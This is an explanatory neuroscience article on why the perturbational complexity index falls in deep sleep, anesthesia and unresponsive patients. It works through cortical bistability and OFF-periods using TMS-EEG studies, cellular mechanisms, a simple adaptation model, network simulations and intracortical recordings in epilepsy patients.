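# Cortical bistability and OFF-periods as the mechanism behind low perturbational complexity

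## The complexity index and the puzzle of the active but unconscious cortex

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how varied and widespread the brain's response is to a pulse applied directly to the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It is high in people who are awake or dreaming, and low in deep sleep, under several general anesthetics, and in many patients who open their eyes after a coma but show no sign of awareness. The leading explanation for the low values is cortical bistability, a tendency of cortical circuits to fall silent briefly after their activity rises. Neurophysiologists call this silence an OFF-period. Because the pulse itself raises activity, it may trigger an OFF-period that cuts the response short.

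### Testing the cortex without behavior or report

Physicians usually judge whether patients are conscious by what they do, such as following a moving object with their eyes or squeezing a hand when asked. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, give the standard categories. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS), formerly called the vegetative state, open their eyes, have cycles of sleep and waking and react reflexively to pain, but do nothing purposeful. Patients in a minimally conscious state do a few purposeful things but cannot communicate. But a brain injury can take away movement, language or hearing without taking away experience. People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but may be able to show it only by moving their eyes up and down.

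One way around the problem is to stimulate the cortex itself and record its response. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), an operator holds a coil against the scalp and passes a current of about 5,000 amperes through it for a few hundred microseconds. The changing magnetic field crosses the skull and induces an electric field in the brain, which makes neurons fire. With the usual figure-eight coil, the induced field falls to half its maximum within about 1.2 to 1.4 cm of the cortical surface, so the pulse acts mainly on superficial cortex. At the same time, electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's voltage millisecond by millisecond through electrodes on the scalp. In patients who already have electrodes inside the skull, as some people with epilepsy do, a brief electrical pulse can replace the magnetic one.

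A single response is hard to distinguish from ongoing brain activity, so experimenters repeat the pulse, typically more than 100 times, and average the recordings. Averaging leaves the deterministic response, which they can attribute to the pulse because it repeats from trial to trial. The coil also clicks, which evokes a separate brain response if the subject hears it, so experimenters play masking noise. The measurement does not require the subject to hear, understand or do anything.

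### What the index measures

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, reduced this response to a single number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They estimated which places on the cortical surface were responding significantly at each moment in the 300 milliseconds after the pulse, and recorded the results in a grid of ones and zeros, with places along one side and time along the other. They then compressed the grid, as a computer compresses a file, and corrected the result for how much activity the grid contained. The PCI is higher when the grid is harder to compress.

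A low score can arise in two ways. The grid is nearly empty if only the cortex near the coil responds, and it is full but repetitive if the whole cortex switches on and off together. Either grid can be described briefly. A high score requires many areas to respond, each with its own time course.

In one awake volunteer, a pulse that induced 90 volts per meter at the cortex gave a PCI of 0.51. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. When the experimenters raised the field to 160 volts per meter, the sleeping brain produced a large wave that involved many regions for a few hundred milliseconds, but the PCI was still only 0.23. A measure based only on how far the response spread would have scored this wave much closer to the waking response.

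The full data set covered 52 people:

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol, deep | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| UWS | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

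In healthy people, the waking and unconscious ranges do not overlap, and in waking subjects neither the site nor the strength of the pulse significantly affected the score. Lighter propofol sedation, under which subjects still reacted to a loud call or a mild shake, gave intermediate values of 0.34 to 0.42. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, the complexity of the response grew at a similar rate in every condition. After that, it kept growing in the waking brain but leveled off in the unconscious one. Whatever lowers the index therefore acts early, but does not prevent the cortex from reacting to the pulse.

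These values came from the sample used to develop the measure. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) calibrated it on a benchmark group of 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. The group included healthy subjects and brain-injured patients able to communicate. The researchers took measurements during wakefulness, unconsciousness and what they call disconnected consciousness, in which a person does not respond at the time but afterwards recounts an experience, as after a dream. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious measurements without error.

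The researchers chose the cutoff to fit those same 150 people, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than the test on new patients. Casarotto and colleagues applied the cutoff to 38 minimally conscious patients, using each patient's highest value from several recordings, and 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7%. In a smaller replication, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients from an independently collected sample scored above the cutoff, which is nearly the same rate.

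The results for UWS patients are harder to interpret. Of the 43 in the 2016 study, 21 had a measurable response with a low score, 13 had no response to the pulse, which counts as a PCI of zero, and nine scored in the range of conscious people. In the replication, four of 11 scored in that range. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that such patients may keep a capacity for consciousness that their behavior does not express. That is plausible, given how the index performs elsewhere, but nobody can check it against the patients' own reports, and a false positive would produce the same high score.

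All of this depends on a working definition of consciousness, which Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) state in *Consciousness and complexity*. Researchers take consciousness to be present if a person reports an experience, immediately or on waking, or shows minimal but reliable behavioral signs of it, and absent otherwise. This would misclassify a person who had an experience and forgot it. The definition is workable for healthy sleepers because an experimenter can wake and question them, which is one reason so much of the work on the mechanism begins with sleep.

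### A cortex that keeps firing

The two main forms of sleep are non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) and rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. NREM sleep begins with a light transitional stage and deepens, usually early in the night, into stage N3, which older papers split into stages 3 and 4. People report vivid dreams most often after REM sleep. Someone in REM sleep is about as unresponsive as someone in N3, but the one volunteer whom Casali and colleagues measured in both had a PCI of 0.46 in REM sleep, within the waking range, and reported a dream on waking. This is weak evidence, from one person, that PCI does not simply track responsiveness.

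Slow waves, which are large deflections below 4 Hz, dominate the EEG of N3. They reflect many cortical neurons alternating nearly in step between two states. Recordings from inside a neuron show an up-state, in which the membrane is depolarized (less negative than at rest) and the neuron fires, and a down-state, in which the membrane is hyperpolarized (more negative) and the neuron is silent. Recordings from outside the cells show the same alternation as ON-periods with spikes and OFF-periods without them.

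People woken from deep sleep early in the night often have nothing to report. Massimini, Tononi and Huber (2009) write in *Slow waves, synaptic plasticity and information processing* that the first NREM episode is the only phase of a healthy adult's life in which the person may deny having experienced anything at all. However, some awakenings from deep sleep do yield a dream, particularly towards morning.

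Tononi and Massimini (2008), in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?*, review the obvious explanations for those blank stretches, including that the brain shuts down, and find evidence against each. Average firing rates in deep NREM sleep are comparable to those of quiet wakefulness. Sensory signals still reach the cortex. Fast synchronized rhythms, which some researchers had linked to consciousness, are weak in NREM sleep, but according to some studies they are equally weak in REM sleep, when people dream. Synchrony between distant regions in slower rhythms increases in NREM sleep.

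Cortical neurons also remain responsive during sleep. Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain*, review recordings from human auditory cortex in which music evoked very similar high-frequency activity in wakefulness and NREM sleep. They also describe neurons in the cat's cortex that were about as excitable in slow-wave sleep as in wakefulness, judged by the number of spikes a standard current injection produced. In their account, activity during sleep fails to spread over long distances.

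*Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues, 2005) showed this failure in humans. Effective connectivity is the causal influence that one brain area has on another at a given time, as distinct from the anatomical fibers between them. The researchers applied TMS to the premotor cortex, a frontal region involved in planning movement, while volunteers lay with their eyes closed and passed from wakefulness into deep sleep. During wakefulness, the first response, about 15 milliseconds after the pulse, was followed by a sequence of waves that reached connected areas several centimeters away, including some in the opposite hemisphere. Activity locked to the pulse continued until about 300 milliseconds after it.

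In deep NREM sleep, the first wave of the response was slower than in wakefulness and about twice as large. The response did not spread beyond the stimulated site, and no activity time-locked to the pulse remained after 150 milliseconds. In one volunteer, only 15 minutes separated the waking and sleeping measurements. The fibers between areas cannot have disappeared in that time, so the cause had to be a change in how the cortex was working.

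Tononi and Massimini proposed that the cause was bistability. In NREM sleep, certain potassium currents grow with a neuron's recent activity and push it towards a down-state. Any local burst of firing, whether spontaneous or evoked by a pulse, would then soon end in silence, and activity could not spread much further. This can be tested, because if the same tendency produces natural slow waves and blocks the spread of activity, a strong enough pulse should set off a complete slow wave.

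*Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues, 2007) varied the strength and site of the magnetic pulse in sleeping volunteers. Over sensorimotor cortex, pulses above 130% of motor threshold (the lowest strength that reliably makes a muscle twitch) evoked waves that met the usual criteria for a natural slow wave. With suitable settings, every pulse evoked one. The wave began under the coil and spread across the cortex "like an oil-spot", in the words of Massimini, Tononi and Huber, without the area-by-area sequence that the same pulse evoked in waking subjects. No pulse triggered a slow wave during wakefulness.

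The strong pulses also triggered slow waves in lighter NREM sleep, when the background EEG looked fairly calm. Bistability can therefore be present without spontaneous slow waves, and a recording of spontaneous activity might miss it. Together, the two experiments explain how a low score can arise from either a weak pulse, whose response stays local, or a strong one, whose response is much the same everywhere.

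### The hypothesis

Put together, the account has four links:

1. The pulse makes cortical neurons fire, and in a bistable cortex this burst of firing tips them into an OFF-period.
2. The OFF-period ends the deterministic response. When the neurons start to fire again, their activity no longer depends on the pulse.
3. With the trace of the pulse gone, areas cannot go on influencing one another in the specific sequence seen in wakefulness, and large-scale interactions do not build up.
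4. The recorded pattern is therefore short and local, or widespread and uniform. It compresses easily, and PCI falls.

The sleep experiments of 2005 and 2007 mainly showed that the pulse produced a simple response, and the researchers inferred the neuronal silence in between. Scalp EEG cannot show whether individual neurons have stopped firing, so they relied on the resemblance between the evoked waves and slow waves in cats, where electrodes inside neurons had recorded the down-state directly. Massimini, Tononi and Huber acknowledged that a local increase in inhibition might instead stop the activity from spreading. As late as 2023, Mao wrote in *Investigating the Role of Cerebral Cortex in Consciousness* that earlier work in humans and rodents had given no direct evidence that cortical neurons stop firing after the pulse.

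The second link also needs its own evidence, because neurons could pause for a tenth of a second and then resume in a pattern that still depended on where and when the pulse arrived. An OFF-period would then occur without loss of the deterministic response, and there would be no obvious reason for the index to fall as far as it does.

Even if all four links were demonstrated, they would explain a low PCI score but would not by themselves show what consciousness is. Tononi and Massimini designed their experiments to test a prediction of integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it has many possible states and cannot be split into independent parts. The results fit that prediction. But researchers infer an absence of experience from a low PCI because scores agree with people's reports, and one can accept that agreement without accepting the theory.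 Sarasso and colleagues, several of whom helped develop PCI, counted 182 studies of consciousness that used complexity-related measures, by researchers with quite different theoretical views. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on another property of the cortex that OFF-periods also disrupt would expect the same low scores.

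## Why active cortex falls silent

In this account, a burst of firing tips neurons into silence. Cortical neurons also fall silent without a pulse, and most of what physiologists know about the causes comes from these spontaneous silences. Steriade and colleagues (1993), in *A Novel Slow (Less-than-1 Hz) Oscillation of Neocortical Neurons in Vivo*, recorded from inside 254 neurons in the visual, motor and association cortex of anesthetized cats. In 88% of them, the membrane stayed depolarized for 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, while the neuron fired, and then hyperpolarized for about a second. The cycle repeated less than once per second, in time with slow waves in the EEG. Neurons recorded in pairs went quiet together.

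The cortex can produce this rhythm alone. In the cats, the rhythm continued after the researchers destroyed all the cells that project to the recorded neurons from the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. Thin slices of ferret cortex in a dish also produce it. Compte, Sanchez-Vives and colleagues (2003) report in *Cellular and Network Mechanisms of Slow Oscillatory Activity* that the main requirement is a bath whose ion concentrations are closer to those of the fluid in a living brain than the usual solutions are. In this bath, activity starts in the deep layers, travels across the slice at about 10 mm per second and is followed by two to four seconds of silence. Drugs that block the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, abolish the up-state.

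Neurons stay active in an up-state because they excite one another, while inhibitory neurons limit the firing. Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues argue in *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (2025) that a slow oscillation needs little more than this mutual excitation and some form of adaptation, meaning any slow process that builds up with firing and then opposes it. The cortex has several such processes, and they can act together.

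### Potassium currents

Potassium is more concentrated inside a neuron than outside, so when potassium channels open, positive charge flows out and the membrane becomes more negative. Some of these channels open when sodium or calcium builds up inside the cell. Sodium enters with every spike, calcium often does too, and both accumulate during sustained firing. As more channels open, the neuron needs more and more input to keep firing. Once firing stops, the cell gradually removes the extra sodium and calcium, the channels close and the neuron recovers.

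When Steriade and colleagues let cesium, which blocks potassium channels, diffuse into a neuron, the long hyperpolarizations became smaller or shorter. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues report that down-states last longer when neurons fired faster in the preceding up-state, as expected if firing builds up the current that silences them. They also describe two less direct ways firing can silence neurons. Firing leaves extra potassium outside the cells, which stimulates a pump that expels more positive charge than it takes in. Another type of potassium channel opens when a cell's energy supply runs low.

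These currents can explain why the same cortex behaves differently in sleep and wakefulness. During wakefulness, cells in the brainstem and at the base of the forebrain release norepinephrine and acetylcholine widely across the cortex, and both suppress the potassium currents that follow firing. As a person enters NREM sleep, the levels of these transmitters fall and the currents grow. Destexhe and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the M-current, a potassium current that acetylcholine reduces. They also note that adding both kinds of transmitter to a slice makes its activity resemble wakefulness.

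Compte and colleagues tested whether such a current could produce the rhythm in a slice. They simulated 1,024 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and 256 inhibitory neurons along a line 5 mm long. Mutual excitation sustained the up-state until a sodium-dependent potassium current ended it. When they imitated the known effects of acetylcholine and similar substances, the network switched to continuous firing.

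In living animals, the input resistance of cortical neurons (how far the voltage moves for a given injected current) rises gradually during an up-state. Open potassium channels should lower resistance by making the membrane leakier, so some researchers concluded that up-states end because excitatory synapses weaken, not because potassium channels open. But in their model, a potassium current ended every up-state, and resistance was still lowest early in the up-state and highest at the end of the down-state, as in the animals. The rise in resistance is therefore compatible with either explanation.

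### Inhibition that grows with activity

Inhibitory neurons release GABA, which acts on two types of receptor. GABA-A receptors let chloride into the cell and act within milliseconds. GABA-B receptors act more slowly, through chemical messengers that open potassium channels. According to Sanchez-Vives and colleagues, GABA-B receptors prolong down-states and make the switch from up-state to down-state more abrupt.

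The cat recordings suggest that fast inhibition also contributes. Steriade and colleagues found that extra chloride inside a neuron, which weakens the effect of GABA-A receptors, reduced the long hyperpolarizations much as cesium did. But fast inhibition cannot be the only thing that stops firing. When a drug blocks GABA-A receptors in slices, they produce epilepsy-like discharges that spread about ten times faster than normal up-states but still end.

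More direct evidence comes from Zucca and colleagues (2017), who used light to control two large classes of inhibitory neurons in anesthetized and unanesthetized mice in *An inhibitory gate for state transition in cortex*. Manipulating either class affected transitions from up-state to down-state and back. Manipulating a small group of these neurons altered cortical activity millimeters away. Inhibition can therefore start an OFF-period as well as deepen one that has already begun, and it also helps determine when firing resumes.

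Martinotti cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, could easily play this part. They belong to one of the two classes in Zucca's experiments and contact the outermost branches of pyramidal cells. *Genetic dissection of GABAergic neural circuits in mouse neocortex* explains that the excitatory synapses onto Martinotti cells strengthen during repeated firing. A single spike from a pyramidal cell has little effect on them, but a sustained burst drives them strongly, and they then inhibit the pyramidal cells. This inhibition grows with recent activity, so it is a form of network adaptation, even though no single neuron has become less excitable by firing.

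Some inhibitory neurons have long axons and can affect distant cortex directly. *Neocortical long-range inhibition promotes cortical synchrony and sleep* describes an experiment in which a virus, injected at 22 sites in the mouse cortex, allowed a drug to activate one such type, the Sst-Chodl cells. The mice spent longer in slow-wave sleep after receiving the drug. *Layer-Specific Physiological Features and Interlaminar Interactions in the Primary Visual Cortex* describes a small group of neurons in layer 6, the deepest cortical layer, that fires selectively during the down-state, so an OFF-period evidently does not require every neuron to stop. The identity of these neurons is unknown.

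### Weakened synapses and lost input

A synapse can also weaken with use. Each spike releases part of the available transmitter, and if spikes arrive faster than the synapse can replenish it, later spikes have less effect. Recovery from this weakening, called synaptic depression, can take about a second. During an up-state, excitation might therefore decline until the neurons can no longer keep one another firing.

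Measurements in slices weaken the case that synaptic depression dominates. In *Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity in an Active Cortical Network*, researchers stimulated layer 4 twice in quick succession and recorded the responses of neurons in the layers above. In slices with a slow oscillation, the second response was 1.8 times as large as the first after a gap of 25 ms, and 1.6 times as large after 50 ms. Silent slices showed less strengthening. But the excitation that sustains an up-state comes largely from connections among layer 5 neurons, which these measurements did not isolate, so depression could still dominate there.

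Whatever starts the silence, loss of excitatory input spreads it. When some neurons stop firing, the neurons they excite lose input, and some of those stop too. Physiologists call this disfacilitation, to distinguish it from active inhibition. Neske (2016), in *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, notes that synaptic input dropped markedly during the silent phases in the early cat recordings. Disfacilitation helps explain why many neurons can stop nearly together even though their potassium currents differ. Damage to the fibers that excite a patch of cortex could therefore make that patch easier to silence, even with no change in its potassium channels.

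### What the thalamus adds

The thalamus is one source of the input that cortical neurons can lose. The thalamic reticular nucleus, an inhibitory sheet around the thalamus, can suppress the thalamic cells that excite the cortex. *Thalamic reticular nucleus induces fast and local modulation of arousal state* showed that stimulating part of this sheet in mice produced slow waves in a local area of cortex. Partly inhibiting it during NREM sleep reduced slow-wave power by 0.45 decibels, or about 10%. Both results would make sense if the nucleus promotes slow waves by reducing thalamic excitation of the cortex.

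Bursts of spikes from thalamic cells may also help to end a silence. These cells have calcium channels that become available only after the membrane has been hyperpolarized for some time. A small depolarization then opens the channels, which depolarize the cell further and often trigger a rapid burst of spikes. This larger depolarization, the low-threshold calcium potential, appears at the start of every up-state in thalamic neurons, according to *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential*. A burst at that moment could help the cortex resume firing, but it would not explain why the cortex stopped.

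Researchers disagree about how much the thalamus contributes to the slow rhythm. Some thalamic nuclei can generate a slow rhythm in a dish under certain conditions, and recordings from people with epilepsy showed activity in the anterior thalamus before slow waves in the cortex. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues cite both findings but still regard the rhythm as fundamentally cortical and think the thalamus influences its timing and spread. The lesion experiments favor their view. The slow oscillation persists in the cortex without thalamic input, and *Slow Wave Sleep Is a Promising Intervention Target for Alzheimer's Disease* notes that it is absent from the thalamus in animals without a cortex.

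### Why firing resumes at variable times

Once potassium currents have decayed and synapses have recovered, the network can become active again, but some neurons have to fire first. In the ferret slices, a few neurons kept firing during the silence, usually more slowly after an up-state and faster before the next one. After Compte and colleagues blocked excitatory transmission, considerable firing remained at four of ten recording sites in layer 5, so some of these neurons can fire without excitatory input from the others. In the simulated slice, spontaneous spikes in a minority of cells were enough to start a wave.

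Layer 5 also tends to resume firing first in sleeping animals. Krone, Yamagata and colleagues (2021), in *A role for the cortex in sleep-wake regulation*, recorded across the layers of the motor cortex in mice. After an OFF-period, neurons in layer 5 fired their first spikes earlier than those in layers 2 and 3, and their firing initially rose more sharply.

Early in a down-state, a stray spike may fail to recruit neighboring neurons because they are still hard to excite. A little later, the same spike may start a new up-state. Chance therefore matters more as the down-state goes on, and two down-states that begin identically can end at different times. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues describe this progression in recordings and simulations, where a down-state begins in a synchronized, predictable way and then becomes more random.

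### A model with one switch and one slow variable

A very small model shows what these mechanisms have in common. Let r be the activity of a network, either 1 (active) or 0 (silent), and let a be its level of adaptation:

r = 1 if w·r + I − a > θ, and r = 0 otherwise

τ · da/dt = b·r − a

The parameter w is how strongly active neurons excite one another, I is the input from elsewhere, and θ is the firing threshold. With time constant τ, a approaches b while the network is active and decays towards zero while it is silent. Suppose w = 1, I = 0.6, θ = 0.5 and τ = 100 ms.

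An active network excites itself, so it keeps firing while 1 + 0.6 − a is greater than 0.5, or while adaptation (a) is below 1.1. A silent network lacks that extra excitation, so it resumes firing only when 0.6 − a is greater than 0.5, or when a falls below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 1.1, the network stays in its current state. Silence therefore lasts for some time, because adaptation has to fall from 1.1 to below 0.1 before the network restarts.

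A pulse makes the neurons fire harder than usual for a moment, which quickly raises adaptation. Since r cannot exceed 1 here, a sudden addition of 0.4 to a can represent the effect of that burst. What happens next depends on b:

| Strength of adaptation, b | Without a pulse | With a pulse that adds 0.4 to a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Continuous firing, with a at 0.3 | a rises to 0.7 and firing continues |
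| 0.8 | Continuous firing, with a at 0.8 | a rises to 1.2 and the network is silent for about 248 ms |
| 1.2 | About 240 ms of firing and 240 ms of silence, in alternation | The pulse changes the timing of the alternation |

After the pulse, a decays as 1.2·e^(−t/100), with t in milliseconds, so it reaches 0.1 after 100·ln 12, or about 248 ms. At b = 1.2, the network needs no pulse, because a rises towards 1.2 and passes 1.1 on the way.

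Without a pulse, the networks with b = 0.3 and b = 0.8 both fire continuously, but the second is closer to falling silent. A burst has to add more than 0.8 to silence the first network, but only a little more than 0.3 to silence the second.

### Silence alone does not erase the pulse

The network with b = 0.8 starts firing again 248 ms after every pulse. If an experimenter averaged the responses to 100 pulses, the restart would appear as a sharp step at 248 ms. It would be a late part of the deterministic response, and anything the network did next would also happen at a fixed time after the pulse. A gap in firing alone therefore does not explain why the trace of the stimulus disappears. The restart time also has to vary from trial to trial.

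A little noise in the input is enough to make the network restart at different times on different trials. If I is 0.65 on one trial, the network resumes when a falls to 0.15, which takes 208 ms. If I is 0.55 on another, a has to fall to 0.05, which takes 318 ms. These restarts are 110 ms apart, longer than a full cycle of a 10 Hz wave, so activity at that frequency or above would largely cancel in the average. The gap is large because adaptation changes very slowly at the end of its decay, so a small difference in the level needed makes a large difference in the time taken to reach it.

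Differences in adaptation when the pulse arrives matter less in this model. If a is 1.0 rather than 0.8, the restart comes only about 15 ms later. In real cortex, both kinds of variation occur at once, and different areas may restart at different times.

### Two senses of "bistability"

Physiologists call the cortex bistable when it tends to fall into an OFF-period after a rise in activity. In mathematics, a system is bistable if it has two stable states for the same parameters and stays in either one until something disturbs it. The model with b = 0.8 is bistable in the physiologists' sense but not the mathematical one, because its silence always ends on its own. Both firing and silence would be stable if a were fixed at 0.5, for example, but a changes and eventually ends the silence.

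This network is excitable in the mathematical sense. Its only stable state is continuous firing, and after a large enough disturbance it takes a long route back to that state. The network with b = 1.2 has no stable state, so it oscillates.

With less input, the same model becomes bistable in the mathematical sense. If b is still 0.8 but I falls to 0.45, an active network stays active, because a settles at 0.8 and firing stops only when a exceeds 0.95. A silent network also stays silent, even after a has decayed to zero, because the input is below the threshold of 0.5. The pulse would then silence the network indefinitely, unless a chance fluctuation restarted it. If b is 1.2 at this lower input, silence is the only stable state, and a brief push produces an up-state lasting about 157 ms.

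Modelers have used several of these regimes to describe slow oscillations. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues list 12 models of a single population of neurons, including those of Jercog and colleagues (2017) and Levenstein and colleagues (2019). In these models, the population's activity either settles at fixed levels or cycles between them. The slow process may be a potassium current, synaptic depression or GABA-B inhibition.

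The timing of up-states and down-states gives some indication of the network's regime. An oscillator with little noise switches at regular intervals, whereas a mathematically bistable network switches only when fluctuations push it from one state to the other. In recordings from the cat's visual cortex, up-states last anywhere from milliseconds to seconds. *Irregular dynamics in up and down cortical states* (Mejias, Kappen and Torres, 2010) reproduced a similar spread in a model network with two stable firing rates and synapses that weaken with use. In the model, the probability of an up-state of duration T falls roughly as T^(−3/2), so one lasting four times as long is about eight times less likely. This happened only if the synapses recovered slowly from use and their strength also varied at random.

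Irregular timing does not show which regime the cortex is in, because noise would also make an excitable network fall silent at irregular intervals. The regime matters less for the response to a pulse than it might seem, because excitable, oscillating and mathematically bistable networks can all fall silent after a burst, and noise can vary when each recovers.

### Finding OFF-periods that rarely occur spontaneously

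In *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity*, Cattani, Galluzzi and colleagues (2023) studied these regimes in a more realistic network of 6,300 excitatory and 2,580 inhibitory neurons, based on a model that reproduces slow oscillations in layer 5 of the rat's visual cortex. Each time an excitatory neuron spikes, its adaptation increases, then decays with a time constant of 150 ms. The researchers varied the strength of adaptation and of external excitation, which correspond to b and I in the small model.

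Cattani and colleagues first carried out a bifurcation analysis, which maps the parameter values at which a system's behavior changes qualitatively. They applied it to equations for the average firing rates of an infinitely large network. When adaptation is weak and excitation strong, firing settles at a high rate. With stronger adaptation, this steady state becomes unstable at a Hopf bifurcation, and the network starts cycling between high and low rates. With stronger adaptation still, it spends most of its time at a low rate. For some parameter values the network is also bistable in the mathematical sense, but Cattani and colleagues distinguish this from cortical bistability and leave it aside.

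The boundaries are less sharp in the network of individual neurons. The network is finite, so its total activity fluctuates, and near the boundary it occasionally drops into an OFF-period by chance. The researchers kept outside excitation constant, chose five strengths of adaptation and looked for OFF-periods in 50 two-second trials, both with and without a pulse. They modeled the pulse as a fourfold increase in the rate of outside input for 2 ms.

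| Adaptation (mV/s) | State that the activity resembles | Spontaneous trials with an OFF-period | Trials with an OFF-period after a pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Wakefulness | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | Lighter NREM sleep | 6% | 76% |
| 45 | Stage N3 | 76% | 100% |
| 57.5 | Anesthesia | 100% | 100% |
| 90 | Burst suppression (long silences between bursts) | 100% | 100% |

The researchers partly built in the contrast between wakefulness and N3 after a pulse by choosing a pulse strong enough to silence the N3-like network every time but too weak to silence the wake-like one. At 40 mV/s, three pulses in four triggered an OFF-period, although one occurred spontaneously only about every 16 seconds. The researchers did not choose the pulse to produce this result.

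The small model suggests why. At 40 mV/s, the network is close to the point where it can no longer sustain firing, as the small network is at b = 0.8. Its own fluctuations rarely raise adaptation enough to stop the firing, but a pulse makes many neurons fire together and raises adaptation in all of them at once. This explanation fits the slow waves that strong magnetic pulses triggered in volunteers during light sleep.

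Cattani and colleagues found large differences between spontaneous and evoked OFF-periods in about a tenth of the parameter combinations they examined. At very high excitation, some networks had no spontaneous OFF-periods but fell silent after about 84% of pulses. Reducing outside excitation while keeping adaptation constant could also bring a network into this region, which is one way the loss of connections after an injury might lead to OFF-periods in an awake patient. Changing adaptation generally had more effect than changing excitation.

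The comparison with human data is qualitative. The simulation gives the firing rate of a small population, whereas scalp electrodes record a voltage from a much larger area of cortex. Cattani and colleagues did not try to match the size or exact duration of the human responses.

### How two groups of neurons lose the trace

To study how an OFF-period affects communication between areas, Cattani and colleagues connected two identical networks. Only excitatory neurons projected between the networks, with average delays of 50 ms in one direction and 55 ms in the other. The researchers stimulated the first network 250 times at each of two adaptation strengths, 48 and 78 mV/s, without changing the connections. These adaptation strengths are not directly comparable with those for the single network, because the second network adds excitation and the researchers also removed the random differences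 between synaptic strengths.

At the lower strength, the modules passed activity back and forth, and the pulse produced several waves that repeated from trial to trial. At the higher strength, the pulse produced only a few oscillations before a marked OFF-period. Activity then returned at many frequencies, but its phase was no longer consistently related to the pulse.

The researchers measured this with intertrial coherence, which is equivalent to the phase-locking factor (PLF). It measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the signal's phase repeats across trials at a given time after the pulse. They averaged it over 5 to 30 Hz and counted it only where power had risen above its level before the pulse, because a shared silence might otherwise look like consistent timing. After the OFF-period, power was high but phase locking was not significant. The neurons were firing again, but an experimenter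 could no longer attribute the pattern to the pulse.

Strong adaptation stopped the exchange between the modules, and the time at which it resumed varied from trial to trial. Cattani and colleagues give two main reasons for this variation. The level of adaptation when the pulse arrived differed between trials, and random fluctuations, which arise because the population is finite, determined when the population escaped from the silent state.

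The simulation cannot show which cellular process silences the human cortex. Its equations represent a potassium current, but Cattani and colleagues point out that models with synaptic depression or slow GABA inhibition behave similarly. The simulation also leaves out the thalamus, and its two modules are too few to represent interactions across a whole cortex. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (2023), Goldman, Kusch and colleagues connected 68 simulated regions according to a map of human fiber tracts. PCI dropped sharply when they raised the adaptation current from 40 to 60 picoamperes.

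## What a pulse does in the sleeping human brain

In a simulated network, a pulse loses its influence when the neurons fall silent and then restart at a different time on each trial. Testing whether this happens in people requires recording directly from the cortex, which is possible in some patients with epilepsy. When drugs do not control their seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes to find where the seizures begin. Clinicians send single electrical pulses through these electrodes to map how the cortex responds, and sometimes repeat the test during sleep because seizures may occur at night.

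Pigorini, Sarasso and colleagues (2015), in *Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep*, compared waking and sleeping responses in eight such patients. Each electrode was a thin shaft with up to 18 contacts, spaced 2 mm apart. The researchers passed a 5 mA pulse between two neighboring contacts 30 times, one to five seconds apart, and recorded from the remaining contacts. For each patient, they analyzed responses to stimulation at one site, recorded first in the evening before lights-out and then in stage N3.

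Epilepsy and the drugs used to treat it can both alter how the cortex responds. Pigorini and colleagues excluded contacts that were in the area where seizures began, were in visibly abnormal tissue, or showed epileptic discharges, but they could not take the patients off their medication for the experiment. The recordings also sample the cortex unevenly because the surgeons placed the electrodes for clinical reasons.

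### A slow wave with a drop in fast activity

The pulse evoked responses at about as many electrode contacts in sleep as in wakefulness. Nearly every contact responded under a lenient threshold, and about half did under the strictest one. The proportion tended to be lower in sleep, but the difference was not significant at any threshold. Some of the responding contacts were in the opposite hemisphere.

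This result seems to conflict with the 2005 scalp recordings, in which the sleeping response did not spread beyond the stimulated site, but the methods differ. An electrical pulse inside the cortex is much more intense than a magnetic one, and a contact inside the cortex can probably detect responses too small to reach the scalp. The result makes it less likely that sleep simply blocks the connections between areas. The signal still arrives, but the cortex that receives it responds differently than in wakefulness.

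In wakefulness, the receiving cortex produced a series of waves that lasted about 500 ms. In N3, it produced a single slow wave with three parts:

| Part of the sleeping response | Timing | Power compared with before the pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak | 10–50 ms | Rises at all frequencies |
| Large deflection in the opposite direction | Peaks at about 200 ms | Falls above 20 Hz |
| Smoother deflection in the first direction | Follows the second part | Recovers to about the waking level between 8 and 100 Hz |

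This wave closely resembled the patients' spontaneous slow waves in shape and size. The fall in power during its second part is called high-frequency suppression and is an indirect sign of an OFF-period. Active neurons make the voltage around them fluctuate rapidly. When they fall silent, these fast fluctuations shrink, even though the slow wave itself is large. Most contacts showed no such suppression in the waking response.

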